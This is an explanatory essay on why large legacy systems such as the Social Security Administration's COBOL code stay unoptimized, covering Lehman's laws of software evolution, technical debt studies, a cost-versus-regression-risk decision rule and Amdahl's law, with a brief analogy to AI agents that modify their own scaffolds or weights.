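# Legacy code, regression risk and why large software systems stay unoptimized

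## What legacy code is and why it is compared with self-modifying AI

Legacy code is code that people still use but that is hard to change safely, usually because tests or knowledge of it are missing. The United States Social Security Administration (SSA), for example, processes retirement and disability claims with programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. *The Social Security Administration's Software Modernization* (2012), by the agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), reported that the agency had over 60 million lines of COBOL in June 2010. In 2015 the agency paid about $930 billion to about 67 million Americans, according to OIG testimony to Congress, *Modernizing Social Security's Information Technology Infrastructure* (2016). *Information Technology* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed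 the retirement system as 31 years old. That system had 162 subsystems, some of them in COBOL and some perhaps newer than the system as a whole.

Any competent engineer could presumably find slow or duplicated parts in a program of that age and size, but nobody has made it lean, even though the agency has repeatedly tried to modernize. It announced a five-year overhaul in 1982. Between 2001 and 2011 it reported spending about $5 billion on modernization, and about two-thirds of the projects GAO reviewed were for modernizing and enhancing existing systems. Another five-year plan began in October 2017, and the agency's technology chief expected the old software to be largely gone by 2022, according to FedScoop's *Social Security's legacy software will be 'substantially gone' by 2022, CIO says*. In 2024, SSA OIG's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* reported that auditors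 from Ernst & Young had found the agency still had no approved strategy for modernizing, replacing or retiring its legacy systems.

Estimates of the work vary widely. In 2005 the contractor Lockheed Martin estimated that moving the COBOL programs to another language would take 10 to 15 years. In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, planned to do it in months, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025), and experts worried that such haste would cause technical problems. A month later Insurance Journal (2025) cited one unnamed source's estimate of three years and about $1 billion, with help from AI. Changes in technology since 2005 explain some of the spread, but the two 2025 estimates also differed by years. The size of the code seems hardly to have changed. SiliconANGLE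 put it at more than 60 million lines in 2025, the same figure as in 2010, though the later number may repeat the earlier count.

AI has made translating legacy code much easier. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's tests of COBOL migration. On Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a separate benchmark in which models rebuild working programs in another language, the best model scored about 70% that month. But Smith counts translation as only half the challenge. The new program must also keep the old one's business rules, arithmetic precision and behavior in daily use, and somebody has to verify that it does.

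Bad management is probably part of the reason old systems stay in use, but so many different organizations have them that it is reasonable to look for causes in the software as well. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came close to blaming management alone in 1986, when it called lack of planning the SSA's greatest management failure and noted that the agency's few computer experts were busy with immediate operational problems. But other agencies have old systems too. GAO's 2025 *Information Technology* report identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization, which were 23 to 60 years old. GAO had made a similar list of ten in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three of them. According to GAO's *Information Technology* report on the tax service, that agency had worked for well over a decade to replace its 60-year-old master file of individual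 taxpayers when it suspended two projects essential to the replacement. GAO was looking for the worst cases, and all of these are public bodies. But technology executives at six of the largest insurance and financial organizations also told the SSA's inspector general that their industries still used COBOL.

### Programs, changes and tests

Programmers write a program as source code, which is text in a language such as COBOL that a computer can translate into instructions and run. They divide a large program into modules, each with its own job. A module has a dependency on another if it cannot work without the other.

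Dependencies allow a small change in one part of a program to do damage far away. The programmer Michael Feathers gives an example from a video store in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code* (2002), a paper that preceded a well-known book of the same title. One module, Pricer, works out what a film costs to rent, and another, Customer, uses those prices. As long as prices reach the rest of the program only through Customer, a programmer who changes Pricer can check the results there and be fairly confident of having caught every effect. If a module called Inventory is then added to list all the films and print a report, prices also reach the rest of the program through Inventory. Pricer is now riskier to change, even though its own code is the same. Design diagrams may not help, because they rarely show every module that uses a given part.

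Suppose a programmer now rewrites Pricer to make it faster. This is optimization, which means changing a system so that it does the same job with less time, memory or money. If the programmer had only rearranged the code to make it easier to read, that would be refactoring, which means restructuring code while intending to leave its behavior unchanged. The programmer checks the customers' bills and finds them correct. The company then sends the new version to its stores as a release, and the inventory report shows the wrong prices.

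That is a regression, something that worked before a change and fails, or works worse, after it. A bug is any mistake in the code that makes a program misbehave, even one that has been there since the first day, whereas a regression takes away something people had come to rely on. Programmers usually guard against regressions with a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that they run on a program after each change. In the video store, the faulty release would have passed a test suite that covered only the bills.

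### Code without tests

Feathers begins with what he calls the emotionally neutral meaning of legacy code, which is code from the past that people maintain because it works. Programmers also use the term as disparaging slang for "difficult-to-change code that we don't understand", according to his 2004 book, excerpted on Literal's *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* page. The book then defines legacy code as "simply code without tests".

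Feathers defines legacy code as code without tests, regardless of its age. The term therefore covers a program finished last week without tests but not a COBOL program from the 1980s with thorough tests. He argues that programmers fear changing a large program mostly because they might introduce subtle bugs without noticing. Changing it would be easy if they were alerted to each mistake, which is roughly what tests do. Without tests, they cannot know whether a change has made things better or worse.

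The tests that Feathers recommends for old code treat its existing behavior as correct, even where the code should have done something else. Fixing any mistakes in that behavior is a separate task. The reason is partly practical, since users of a running system often depend on its current behavior, including its mistakes.

The programmer behind Rhino Mocks, a testing tool, credits Feathers's book with the habit of writing tests rigorously but disputes the definition in a reply titled *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*. One good reason to agree is that a test can show that a change has altered a result, but not why anyone wanted that result. A programmer who does not know why cannot tell a needless rule from a legal requirement.

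Route Fifty's *Rewriting business processes key to SSA modernization* (2016) reported that Robert Klopp, the SSA's technology chief, was less concerned about the cost of the old systems than about who would run them once their builders had retired. The inspector general had given a similar warning about retirements and thin documentation in 2012. The agency disagreed with the resulting recommendation and said its workforce planning was already thorough. It therefore seems best to keep the broader sense of "legacy code", in which either missing tests or missing knowledge can make code unsafe to change. Feathers's narrower definition covers only missing tests, the cause that programmers can most readily address.

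### Programs that can be finished and programs that cannot

Feathers adds that legacy code does no harm by itself; "it only becomes painful when you have to make modifications". Whether an owner can avoid modifying a program depends on what kind of program it is. The standard classification comes from a 1980 paper by Meir Lehman, who began studying how programs change while working at IBM in 1969. The paper distinguishes three types, S, P and E.

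An S-type program has an exact specification that fully determines whether the program is correct. One example is a program that places eight queens on a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) conclude in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* that an S-type program should never reach its users until it is correct, and that it needs no further changes after that.

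A P-type program addresses a problem that people can state but can solve only approximately. Weather forecasting is the usual example. Nobody can compute the atmosphere's behavior exactly, so programmers simplify it and judge the result by comparing the forecast with the weather. When the two disagree, the program has to change, even though the problem is the same.

Lehman wrote that E-type programs "mechanize a human or societal activity". The SSA's benefit system is a clear example. When Congress changes the law on benefits, the agency has to modify its programs, as GAO found it doing in the 2000s. The requirements were also hard to state fully at the start, because human procedures are full of unwritten exceptions. The program also changes the activity it serves. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary on the 1980 paper, quotes Lehman on this point: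 "The program has become a part of the world it models". Once people can file a claim online, for instance, they may file at different times and make different mistakes, and they soon ask for things that no paper form could do.

Lehman wrote in 1980 that P-type programs were also very likely to change without end, although people often conclude that only E-type programs are never finished. Herraiz and colleagues distinguish the two types by whether the problem itself changes. A P-type program's problem stays the same and only people's understanding of it improves, so the work could conceivably end, whereas an E-type program's problem changes, partly because of the program, so there is no final version to reach even in principle. The boundary is blurred in practice. By 1997 Lehman was using "E-type" for any software that deals with a real-world problem, including weather forecasting.

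An E-type program can contain parts that are finished. Lehman thought it was always possible to divide a large system into modules small and exact enough to count as S-type. In a pension system, for example, a routine that rounds a monthly payment to the cent can be permanently correct, even though the system as a whole cannot. Proving every routine correct would not help much, however, because an E-type program may be, in Lehman's words, "formally correct but useless" if its specification no longer matches the world.

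The owner of an E-type program cannot leave it alone indefinitely. A benefit system that nobody changes will eventually pay the wrong amounts. People have to keep changing it, and each change risks a regression, whether or not it makes the program leaner. Lehman's laws of software evolution, which describe the effects of this continual change, came to cover only E-type programs.

### From old programs to self-modifying AI

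An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps. It has two parts, the scaffold and the weights. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the AI model: the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can use, and the control loop that runs it repeatedly until the task is done. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model's neural network behaves. Programmers can read and edit a scaffold like any other source code, but they change weights mostly by further training. An agent with enough access might change either one, by editing its scaffold or by starting a training run that alters its weights.

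If self-modifying AI resembles ordinary software in this respect, an agent's rewriting of itself is laborious and risky, and much of the agent stays as it is, including parts that are slow or redundant or that nobody, including the agent, understands. The economist Robin Hanson similarly expects minds in general to become more fragile and harder to adapt the more they have already adapted. But this is an argument by analogy, from programs that people maintain to agents that would maintain themselves. It has to be tested first against the record of ordinary software and then separately for scaffolds and weights, since it could hold for one and fail for the other.

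## Lehman's laws: do programs grow more complex as they change?

Lehman's laws of software evolution are eight claims about what happens to an E-type program over years of use. The best known is that a program becomes more complex and harder to change as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. If true, this would help explain why old systems stay slow and redundant. Researchers have tested the laws on thousands of programs since the 1980s and found consistent support for only two of the eight. The law about complexity is not one of them, partly because its wording makes it hard to test.

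### From one operating system to eight laws

Lehman's 1969 study at IBM was about how to make the company's programmers more effective. IBM kept it confidential, and Herraiz and colleagues report that it had no impact on the company's practices. But it gave Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady data on OS/360, an IBM operating system that had already gone through a number of releases. They did not have the source code, but their paper *A model of large program development* (1976) lists what they had for each release: its date, how big the system was, how many modules programmers had added, removed or altered, and some information on the labor and computer time used.

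The figures looked random from one release to the next. When Lehman averaged them, some grew smoothly and others stayed about constant, and he came to think that a large project regulates itself. A talk slide titled *Lehman and Belady* gives two of the pair's findings about a large operating system, presumably OS/360. The number of modules grew linearly with the release number, but the number of modules affected grew exponentially, so each release seems to have involved more of the system than the last.

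Lehman presented three laws in a lecture at Imperial College London in 1974. A program in use keeps changing until it is cheaper to replace it. Its entropy, or disorder, increases unless somebody works to reduce it. And its growth may look random over short periods but is smooth over long ones. He added two more laws in 1978 and three in 1996. Along the way he replaced "entropy" with "complexity". In plain words, the 1996 laws are:

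1. Continuing change: people must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
2. Increasing complexity: as people change a program, it becomes more complex and harder to change, unless they work to prevent this.
3. Self-regulation: feedback regulates how a program evolves.
4. Conservation of organizational stability: an organization's rate of work on a program tends to stay constant.
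5. Conservation of familiarity: a program can grow only as fast as people can stay familiar with it.
6. Continuing growth: a program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied.
7. Declining quality: a program's quality appears to decline unless people rigorously adapt it to changes in its surroundings.
8. Feedback system: managers, developers, users and others all influence the process, through many feedback loops at many levels.

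Lehman revised the laws to keep up with changes in how companies developed software. Herraiz and colleagues found that he did not revise the laws in response to studies that contradicted them, and that he rejected changes other researchers proposed.

### The feedback loop and Turski's formula

Using an E-type program keeps creating demand for changes, and programmers usually focus first on the function that users want. Israeli and Feitelson explain in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that programmers therefore tend to add the function as a patch, without regard for the original design. The next programmer then has to work around the patch as well. Each change takes longer while the requests keep coming, so a team of fixed size falls behind unless it spends some time simplifying the program.

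Lehman called such simplification antiregressive work and called adding features progressive work. Both come out of the same budget, so an hour of simplification delays a feature that somebody is waiting for. Skipping simplification also causes delays, but mostly to features that nobody has requested yet.

Wladyslaw Turski, a computer scientist at Warsaw University who worked with Lehman, expressed the slowdown as a formula in 1996:

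S(i+1) = S(i) + E / S(i)²

S(i) is the number of modules in release i, and E is the effort that goes into a release, which the simplest version of the model treats as constant. S(i) is squared because any module might interact with any other. A program with 1,000 modules has about 500,000 pairs of modules, and one with 2,000 has about 2 million, so doubling the size gives programmers four times as many possible interactions to consider.

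Suppose a program has 1,000 modules and its next release adds 100. Then E is 100 × 1,000², or 10⁸. At 2,000 modules, the same effort adds only 10⁸ / 2,000², or 25 modules. The program takes 23 releases to grow from 1,000 modules to 2,000, and about 186 more to reach 4,000. Over many releases, its size grows roughly as the cube root of the release number.

Complexity is hard to measure directly, so many researchers have tested the law of increasing complexity by checking whether programs grow more slowly as they get bigger.

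### Does growth slow down?

The early results were mixed. In a 1988 doctoral thesis that Herraiz and colleagues summarize, Pirzada compared three branches of the Unix operating system: the original research versions from Bell Labs, the academic versions from Berkeley, and a commercial branch from 1983 to 1986. Growth slowed as the laws predict only in the commercial branch. The research branch grew rapidly, and the Berkeley branch's growth accelerated. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure, which he thought constrained growth and made the structure of programs deteriorate. His explanation is plausible, but one commercial branch over about three years is weak evidence for it.

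Lehman's own group found more support for the laws in the 1990s. According to Herraiz and colleagues, *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) supported six of the eight laws and lacked the data to judge the other two, familiarity and quality. Turski's formula also fitted data from industrial projects. The group's simulations also agreed with most of the laws, but they are weaker evidence because the models started from ideas behind the laws, such as the balance between progressive and antiregressive work.

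Then Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), measured 96 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They expected its growth to slow, since volunteers wrote much of it with less planning than a company would impose. Instead it sped up. In their best-fitting curve, the size of the kernel X days after its first official release is

0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

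lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines. The kernel therefore grew by about 250 lines a day at first and by about 1,100 lines a day after 2,000 days.

The kernel grew from about 500 source files to about 5,000. Under Turski's formula, if a file counts as a module, even adding the same number of files in each release would have come to require 100 times the effort. Linux did attract many more contributors, but Godfrey and Tu's breakdown of the code suggests a better explanation for its growth. More than 60% of the code consisted of drivers, the programs that operate particular hardware devices, and drivers are mostly independent of one another. Somebody who writes a driver for a new network card can ignore nearly all the others. The number of interactions to consider therefore grows much more slowly than the square of the program's size, and the formula no longer applies.

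Lehman and his colleagues called Linux an anomaly and objected that the Linux studies used different measures from their own. They had counted modules and plotted them against release numbers, while Godfrey and Tu had counted lines of code and plotted them against calendar time. But Lehman had never specified which measures the laws required, and Herraiz and colleagues cite several studies in which lines and modules gave comparable results.

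The choice between release numbers and calendar time seems to matter more. A project that starts releasing more often can add less in each release and still grow faster each year. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested Turski's formula on nine open-source programs with 705 releases in total. All nine passed when the researchers used release numbers, but only two passed when they used calendar time and counted modules.

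The test by release number was also easy to pass, because it required only a statistically significant correlation between a program's size and the cube root of its release number. Almost any steadily growing program would show one. Samba, a program that lets Windows and Unix computers work together, passed even though its code grew faster and faster over 15 years, from about 5,500 lines to more than a million.

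Israeli and Feitelson later followed Linux through 810 versions, from 1994 to 2008. Growth accelerated up to version 2.5 and then became roughly linear, around the time the developers adopted a new release scheme. Linear growth is still much faster than Turski's formula predicts. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had also expected a slowdown, though for a different reason. He thought the kernel would eventually have most of the functions it needed, but the data suggest he was wrong.

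Koch ran the largest test, on 8,621 projects from the open-source hosting site SourceForge. About 60% grew linearly or slowed down, which seems to support Lehman's laws. But 67.5% of the projects had only one developer, and Herraiz and colleagues point out that many projects on the site were abandoned. An abandoned project stops growing, so it counts in favor of the laws even though nobody is changing it. The 40% that accelerated were usually large and had many contributors, which makes them closer to the programs Lehman had in mind.

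The growth of large open-source programs therefore often seems not to slow. Herraiz and colleagues also conclude that later changes to a program are "not more difficult" than earlier ones, but growth data alone cannot establish this. Growth depends on how many people work on a program as well as how much each of them gets done, and successful open-source projects attract people. Researchers also mostly chose programs that were still active, so they would have missed any that had become too complex to keep developing.

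The commercial programs that Lehman studied grew linearly or more slowly. A company with a fixed staff may well be more prone to the slowdown than a project that keeps gaining volunteers, but few researchers have had good data on commercial programs.

### Which of the other laws survive

The laws of continuing change and continuing growth have held in every test of open-source programs that Herraiz and colleagues list. For continuing change, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Neamtiu and colleagues chose programs that developers were actively maintaining and then checked that the number of changes was not zero. This did not test the more interesting half of the law, that a program becomes less satisfactory if nobody adapts it. Testing that would require following programs that people kept using without changing them.

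The evidence for continuing growth is better. All nine programs in the same study grew, whether the researchers counted lines, modules or definitions. Linux gained functions as well as code. The number of system calls, the requests that other programs can make of the kernel, rose by half during a single series of development versions. Programs sometimes shrink. BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, went from 254,000 lines to 206,000 when its developers rewrote two components, but it soon began growing again.

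Conservation of organizational stability fails for open-source programs, at least on the obvious reading. Neamtiu and colleagues tried three measures of work rate, and none of the nine programs conformed to the law on any of them. Linux also gained contributors for years. Israeli and Feitelson found support for the law only by reading "work rate" differently, for example as the rate of releases. Linux developers put out a fairly steady three to six development releases a month from mid-1996 to mid-2003.

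The evidence for conservation of familiarity is also weak. None of the nine programs conformed to it, and in Linux it holds between minor releases but not between major ones, which bring large changes all at once. Some users respond by staying on an old version for years.

The evidence for self-regulation is indirect. Lehman pointed to ripples in the growth curves, where small releases tend to follow large ones. Israeli and Feitelson saw a similar pattern in Linux, but they also noted that the ripples in one of Lehman's examples could come from alternating major and minor releases rather than self-regulation.

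Torres, Baltes and colleagues tested the law on 95 open-source Java projects in *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025). They measured entropy, a quantity from information theory that is higher when a file contains a more varied and less predictable mix of words or structures. In 34 of the projects, at least one commit (a single recorded change) raised total entropy by 50% or more. They concluded that growth is not smooth and that their data mostly disagree with the law. However, the jumps are weak evidence against Lehman, because his 1974 wording allowed for randomness over short periods and a commit is usually much smaller than the releases he plotted.

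The feedback-system law is hardly testable as it stands, because almost any project with users would have examples of feedback. Linux developers, for instance, changed their release scheme because users disliked waiting so long for new features.

Most measurements go against the law of declining quality. In all nine programs that Neamtiu and colleagues studied, bugs per line of code fell over time. In Linux, a composite index of maintainability rose. But under the law, quality declines unless developers rigorously adapt the program, so its defenders can reply that these programs' developers did.

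### Does complexity increase?

The law of increasing complexity contains a similar exception, and researchers also disagree about what to measure. Israeli and Feitelson used cyclomatic complexity, which is one more than the number of points where a piece of code can branch. A function (a named block of code that does one job) with three yes-or-no decisions scores 4.

By this measure, the average Linux function became simpler over 14 years, and the median score fell from 4 to 2. The share of functions scoring above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15% to about 8%. Yet total complexity rose as the kernel grew. The number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 to about 400. Under one widely used standard, functions scoring above 50 are considered untestable.

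The average fell largely because programmers added many small functions. Suppose a program has ten functions that each score 10, and programmers add forty that each score 1. The average drops from 10 to 2.8, but the total rises from 100 to 140, and the original functions are no easier to understand.

Some of the improvement in Linux was real. One function's complexity score had reached almost 600 when programmers replaced its long list of cases with a table, which cut the score to 6. Even this drop overstates the improvement, because the measure counts cases in a list but not the same cases in a table. Israeli and Feitelson still think the table is easier to maintain, and they seem to be right.

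Other studies show the same split between totals and averages. Neamtiu and colleagues measured common coupling, which occurs when modules share the same data and can therefore affect one another. The total rose in all nine programs, but the average per possible pair of modules rose in only one. That average is very likely to fall as a program grows, even if no module becomes less entangled. For example, if a program doubles in size and each module keeps the same number of connections, the average drops by about half.

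Torres and colleagues say their results agree with the law because total entropy rose over the long run in nearly all of their 95 projects. That rise is mostly what one would expect from programs that keep gaining files. Entropy per file eventually leveled off in 73 of the projects and kept rising in 21.

So total complexity nearly always increases, while complexity per function or per file often does not. Lehman's wording covers both measures without distinguishing them, but which one matters depends on the change. A low average helps a programmer who is fixing a bug inside one small function. Changing how a program stores dates, however, requires finding every place that uses them, and a bigger program probably has more such places.

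Even if researchers agreed on a measure, the law would be hard to refute, because it holds that complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce the complexity". A rise in complexity fits the law, and so does a fall, since somebody presumably did that work. Israeli and Feitelson make this objection themselves. In their own study, they saw signs that Linux programmers had worked to reduce complexity and took this as apparent support for the law, but Herraiz and colleagues list the same study as evidence against it.

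Researchers also disagree about what an older study, by Lawrence in 1982, found. Herraiz and colleagues report that it confirmed the law of increasing complexity, whereas Neamtiu and colleagues report that it found little evidence for any law except continuing change.

To test the law, researchers would have to measure the preventive work separately and check whether programs that received less of it became more complex. This is difficult because programmers often tidy a program while extending it and rarely record how long each task took. In the 1990s, Lehman's own project lacked the data to confirm the law.

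The most defensible version of the law is that a program people keep changing will stay simple only if somebody works to keep it simple. This is weaker than the claim that all programs inevitably decay, but it is more plausible, and none of these tests contradicts it. It also leaves open how often people do this work. In earlier research, Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity. When a release did make a program simpler, this was usually a by-product of a large redesign.

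## When clean-up and optimization pay for themselves

Programmers may rarely set out to simplify a program because doing so often costs more than it saves. Simplifying a program or making it faster delays new features and can break something that works. An owner who leaves slow, tangled code alone may therefore be making a sound decision, depending on what the code costs each month and how likely a change is to go wrong.

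### Technical debt

Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts or outdated design in existing code add to future changes. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managing short-term investments. New kinds of securities kept appearing, and customers valued a quick response at least as much as a program that met their current needs. The team therefore kept extending a working prototype and rewrote its older sections many times.

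Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking out a loan. The loan speeds up development as long as the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Until they do, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt". The principal is the work of correcting the code.

Suppose a programmer can add a new type of bond properly in 15 days, or in 5 by copying and adapting an existing module. The copy saves 10 days now, but programmers then have to make later changes to the rules for bonds in both modules, which takes an extra half day a month. If the company stops handling that type of bond after a year, it has spent 6 extra days on maintenance to save 10, and the shortcut was a good decision. If it keeps the copy for five years, it spends 30 extra days and still has the duplicate code to clean up.

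The comparison with a loan is imperfect because a bank charges interest every month, whereas a shortcut slows programmers only when they work on the code it affects. A clumsy module that nobody needs to change takes up none of their time, though it may still waste computer time. Also, no lender sends a statement, so the owner may not know how large the debt is. Cunningham warned that such debt could bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill.

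### What it costs developers

Most estimates of the interest on technical debt come from asking developers. Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019), in *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt*, asked 43 developers at six companies to report twice a week, for seven weeks, how much of their working time they had lost to technical debt. The average was 23%. The median was lower, at 17%, because six developers who reported losing more than half their time raised the average. In a second study, 47 developers at a German company reported each week on one major piece of work, and the average loss was 28.5%.

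These figures are probably more reliable than the larger ones in circulation. An earlier survey by the same researchers, which relied on one-time estimates, gave 36%, and a 2018 white paper by the payments company Stripe gave 42%. But the lower figures are also weak, because the researchers recruited companies they already worked with, and developers had to judge how long their work would have taken in a hypothetical cleaner program. People also disagree about what counts as waste. One developer thought it quite reasonable to spend 25% of the time maintaining old code, while a manager called a loss of about that size unacceptable.

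The study provides little evidence about very old programs. Only two of its developers worked on software more than 20 years old, and they reported losing 55% of their time. There is some evidence that debt leads to more debt. On 24% of reporting occasions, developers said that existing debt had forced them to add more, though in over half of those cases only "to a very little extent".

In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) scored the quality of each file in 39 companies' codebases and used work records to measure the time from when a developer marked a task as in progress to the last recorded change for it. Tasks in low-quality files took 124% longer on average than tasks in high-quality files, and low-quality files had 15 times as many defects.

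There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Tornhill works for CodeScene, the company that sells the quality score, and the codebases came from its customers through a selection process the researchers kept confidential. A difficult problem can also produce both complicated code and slow work, and cleaning up the code would then save less time than the 124% figure implies. Tornhill and Borg themselves cite a study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, who used a different measure of quality and found no evidence that it affected how long tasks took.

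Google has probably done the most to separate cause from correlation. *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) compared two surveys of the same 2,139 engineers, taken nine months apart. The researchers tracked how each engineer's answers changed, which ruled out fixed differences between people, such as education. Going from very dissatisfied to very satisfied with the quality of a project's code was associated with a rise of about 10.5% in self-rated productivity. In a further analysis, improvements in code quality tended to come before improvements in productivity, and not the other way round.

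This is the best evidence that code quality matters, but the effect is much smaller than *Code Red* suggests. The evidence also rests on engineers' ratings of their own work. Something else that changed between the surveys, such as a new mentor, could have affected both answers.

An owner needs to know what a particular clean-up would save, which is harder to estimate than the average cost of all technical debt. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023) describes how Google tried to detect debt from its records by testing 117 measures, such as the number of "to do" notes in the code, against engineers' complaints about three types of debt. No single measure explained even 1% of the variation in the complaints. Models that combined the measures were usually right when they flagged a problem, but they missed at least three-quarters of the problems that engineers reported.

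The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because debt depends on the available alternatives as well as on the code. A program written in Python 2 carried no debt for that reason until Python 3 became the standard, and it then acquired some even though nobody had changed a line.

Google's surveys suggest that deliberate effort can reduce technical debt. After a campaign of training, tools and better planning, the share of engineers who felt at least moderately hindered by debt or needless complexity fell substantially. Even so, a company may struggle to show the benefit of such work. *What Happens When Technical Debt Vanishes?* (2026), also from Google, examines whether the usual measures of productivity would rise even if a whole class of debt simply disappeared.

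### A decision rule

An owner can decide whether to clean up or speed up a piece of code by comparing the saving with the cost. The change is worth making only if

s·H > C + p·L

Here s is the saving per month, H is the number of months the owner will keep using the program, and C is the labor cost. p is the chance that the change causes a regression that nobody detects before release, and L is the cost of such a regression.

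Suppose that simplifying a billing module would cost $20,000 and save $2,000 a month in programmers' time, and that the company will use the module for another 24 months. The total saving would be $48,000. The work also carries a 5% chance of an undetected regression, which would cost $1 million in wrong bills, refunds and lost customers. The expected cost is $20,000 plus 5% of $1 million, or $70,000, which is more than the saving, so the company should leave the module alone.

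| Case | Saving (s·H) | Labor (C) | Expected loss (p·L) | Total cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $48,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Labor costs $500 | $48,000 | $500 | $50,000 | $50,500 | No |
| p falls to 1% | $48,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Program lasts 36 months | $72,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | Barely |

Even if the labor were free, the change would not be worthwhile, because the expected loss of $50,000 would still exceed the saving. With labor at the original price, the change breaks even when p is 2.8% and is worthwhile at 1%. The 5% is only an assumption, and how often changes break working software is an empirical question. But the example shows how a company could have plenty of capable programmers, or very cheap AI ones, and still be right not to use them on this module.

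L depends on what the program does, and may have little to do with the size of the change. A one-line mistake in a benefit system can cause millions of incorrect payments. The programs that people depend on most have the largest L, which is presumably one reason why the oldest code in banks and government agencies is among the least tidy.

The last row of the table matters because owners often misjudge H. The Social Security Administration's old software, for example, has run past 2022, when it was expected to end. An owner who always expects to replace a program within two years will reject this clean-up every time. If the program lasts another 20 years, the owner will have passed up $480,000 in savings, although each decision looked correct when it was made.

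A company that could not survive a loss of $1 million should demand a larger saving than the rule requires. A clean-up that meets the rule should still wait if the programmers have something more valuable to do. But a clean-up can also make later changes safer as well as quicker, and the owner should count the added safety as part of s.

The person who makes the change may also face different incentives from the owner. A programmer who simplifies the billing module gets little of the $48,000 but will probably get much of the blame for a million-dollar mistake. This could lead programmers to leave code alone even when changing it would benefit the company.

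Programmers often know that code is out of date and keep it anyway. Sridharan, Mäntylä and Rantala (2025), in *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt*, searched more than 9,000 open-source projects and found that over 21% contained comments in which developers admitted that code was aging. One developer wrote, "These are outdated but we'll probably keep them forever anyway for backwards compatibility." That developer apparently thought that removing the code might break other people's programs and that keeping it caused little trouble. The share of projects with outdated code is presumably higher, since many developers would not write a comment about it.

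### How much one faster part can help

When the purpose of a change is speed, s depends on how much of the program's running time the slow part takes up. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 20 of them in one routine. If a programmer makes that routine 10 times faster, it takes 2 seconds and the program takes 82, which is a speedup of only 1.22. Even if the routine took no time, the program would still take 80 seconds, a speedup of 1.25.

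This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes k times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If the code being improved takes up 95% of the running time instead of 20%, the same tenfold improvement makes the whole program 6.9 times faster. Programmers therefore usually measure where a program spends its time before they optimize, and work only on the parts that take up the most.

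The law also explains how a program can be very wasteful without containing anything worth fixing. If a program has 1,000 routines that each take 0.1% of the running time and could each run twice as fast, half of the running time is waste, but fixing one routine saves only 0.05%. If the program uses $100,000 of computer time a month, that is $50 a month, or $1,200 over two years. With L at $1 million, even a 1% chance of an undetected regression has an expected cost of $10,000, so no single routine is worth fixing. Fixing them all would save $50,000 a month, but if each fix carries its own 1% risk, the expected cost rises in proportion to the savings.

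### Who pays for slow software

The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in a 1995 article, "A Plea for Lean Software", that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. People now call this Wirth's law, though Wirth credited the idea to his colleague Martin Reiser. Wirth blamed rapidly improving hardware, which made bloated programs tolerable, and customers who could not tell essential features from nice-to-have ones. The law is doubtful if taken literally, since many tasks that took minutes in 1995 now take seconds, but he was right that programmers use up much of the gain from better hardware.

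In a 2020 article in *Science*, Leiserson and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of how much speed programmers can leave unused. They started with a simple Python program that took about seven hours to multiply two large grids of numbers. Rewriting it in C, a language that gives programmers closer control of the machine, made it 47 times faster. They then divided the work among the computer's 18 processor cores, arranged it to suit the machine's memory, and used special instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version ran in less than half a second, about 60,000 times faster than the original.

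This is an extreme case, and a typical business program cannot become 60,000 times faster. The program here does only one thing, so f is practically 100% and Amdahl's law imposes no limit. Python is also unusually slow for heavy arithmetic, and in practice most people would call a library that experts had already optimized. Still, the example shows that an ordinary, correct program can be far from the best that the hardware can do.

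Software companies leave so much software unoptimized mainly because the wasted time falls on their users. If a program makes each of its million users wait an unnecessary 10 seconds a day, they lose almost 2,800 hours daily between them. Yet few of them would pay much to get 10 seconds back, and a buyer comparing two programs can see a list of features more easily than a small difference in speed. For the seller, s is therefore close to zero, while C, p and much of L are unchanged. Unless the program is slow enough to drive customers away, the seller does better to add a feature.

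Optimization is more likely to pay for itself when one company writes the software and also pays for the computers, as in large data centers. A change that saves 0.05% is worth $50 a month on a $100,000 monthly bill, but $50,000 on a bill of $100 million. Even there, much of the waste remains. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025) report in *ECO* that a large share of the computing in Google's data centers goes to programs that are individually too small to justify optimizing by hand.

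### AI that optimizes code in data centers

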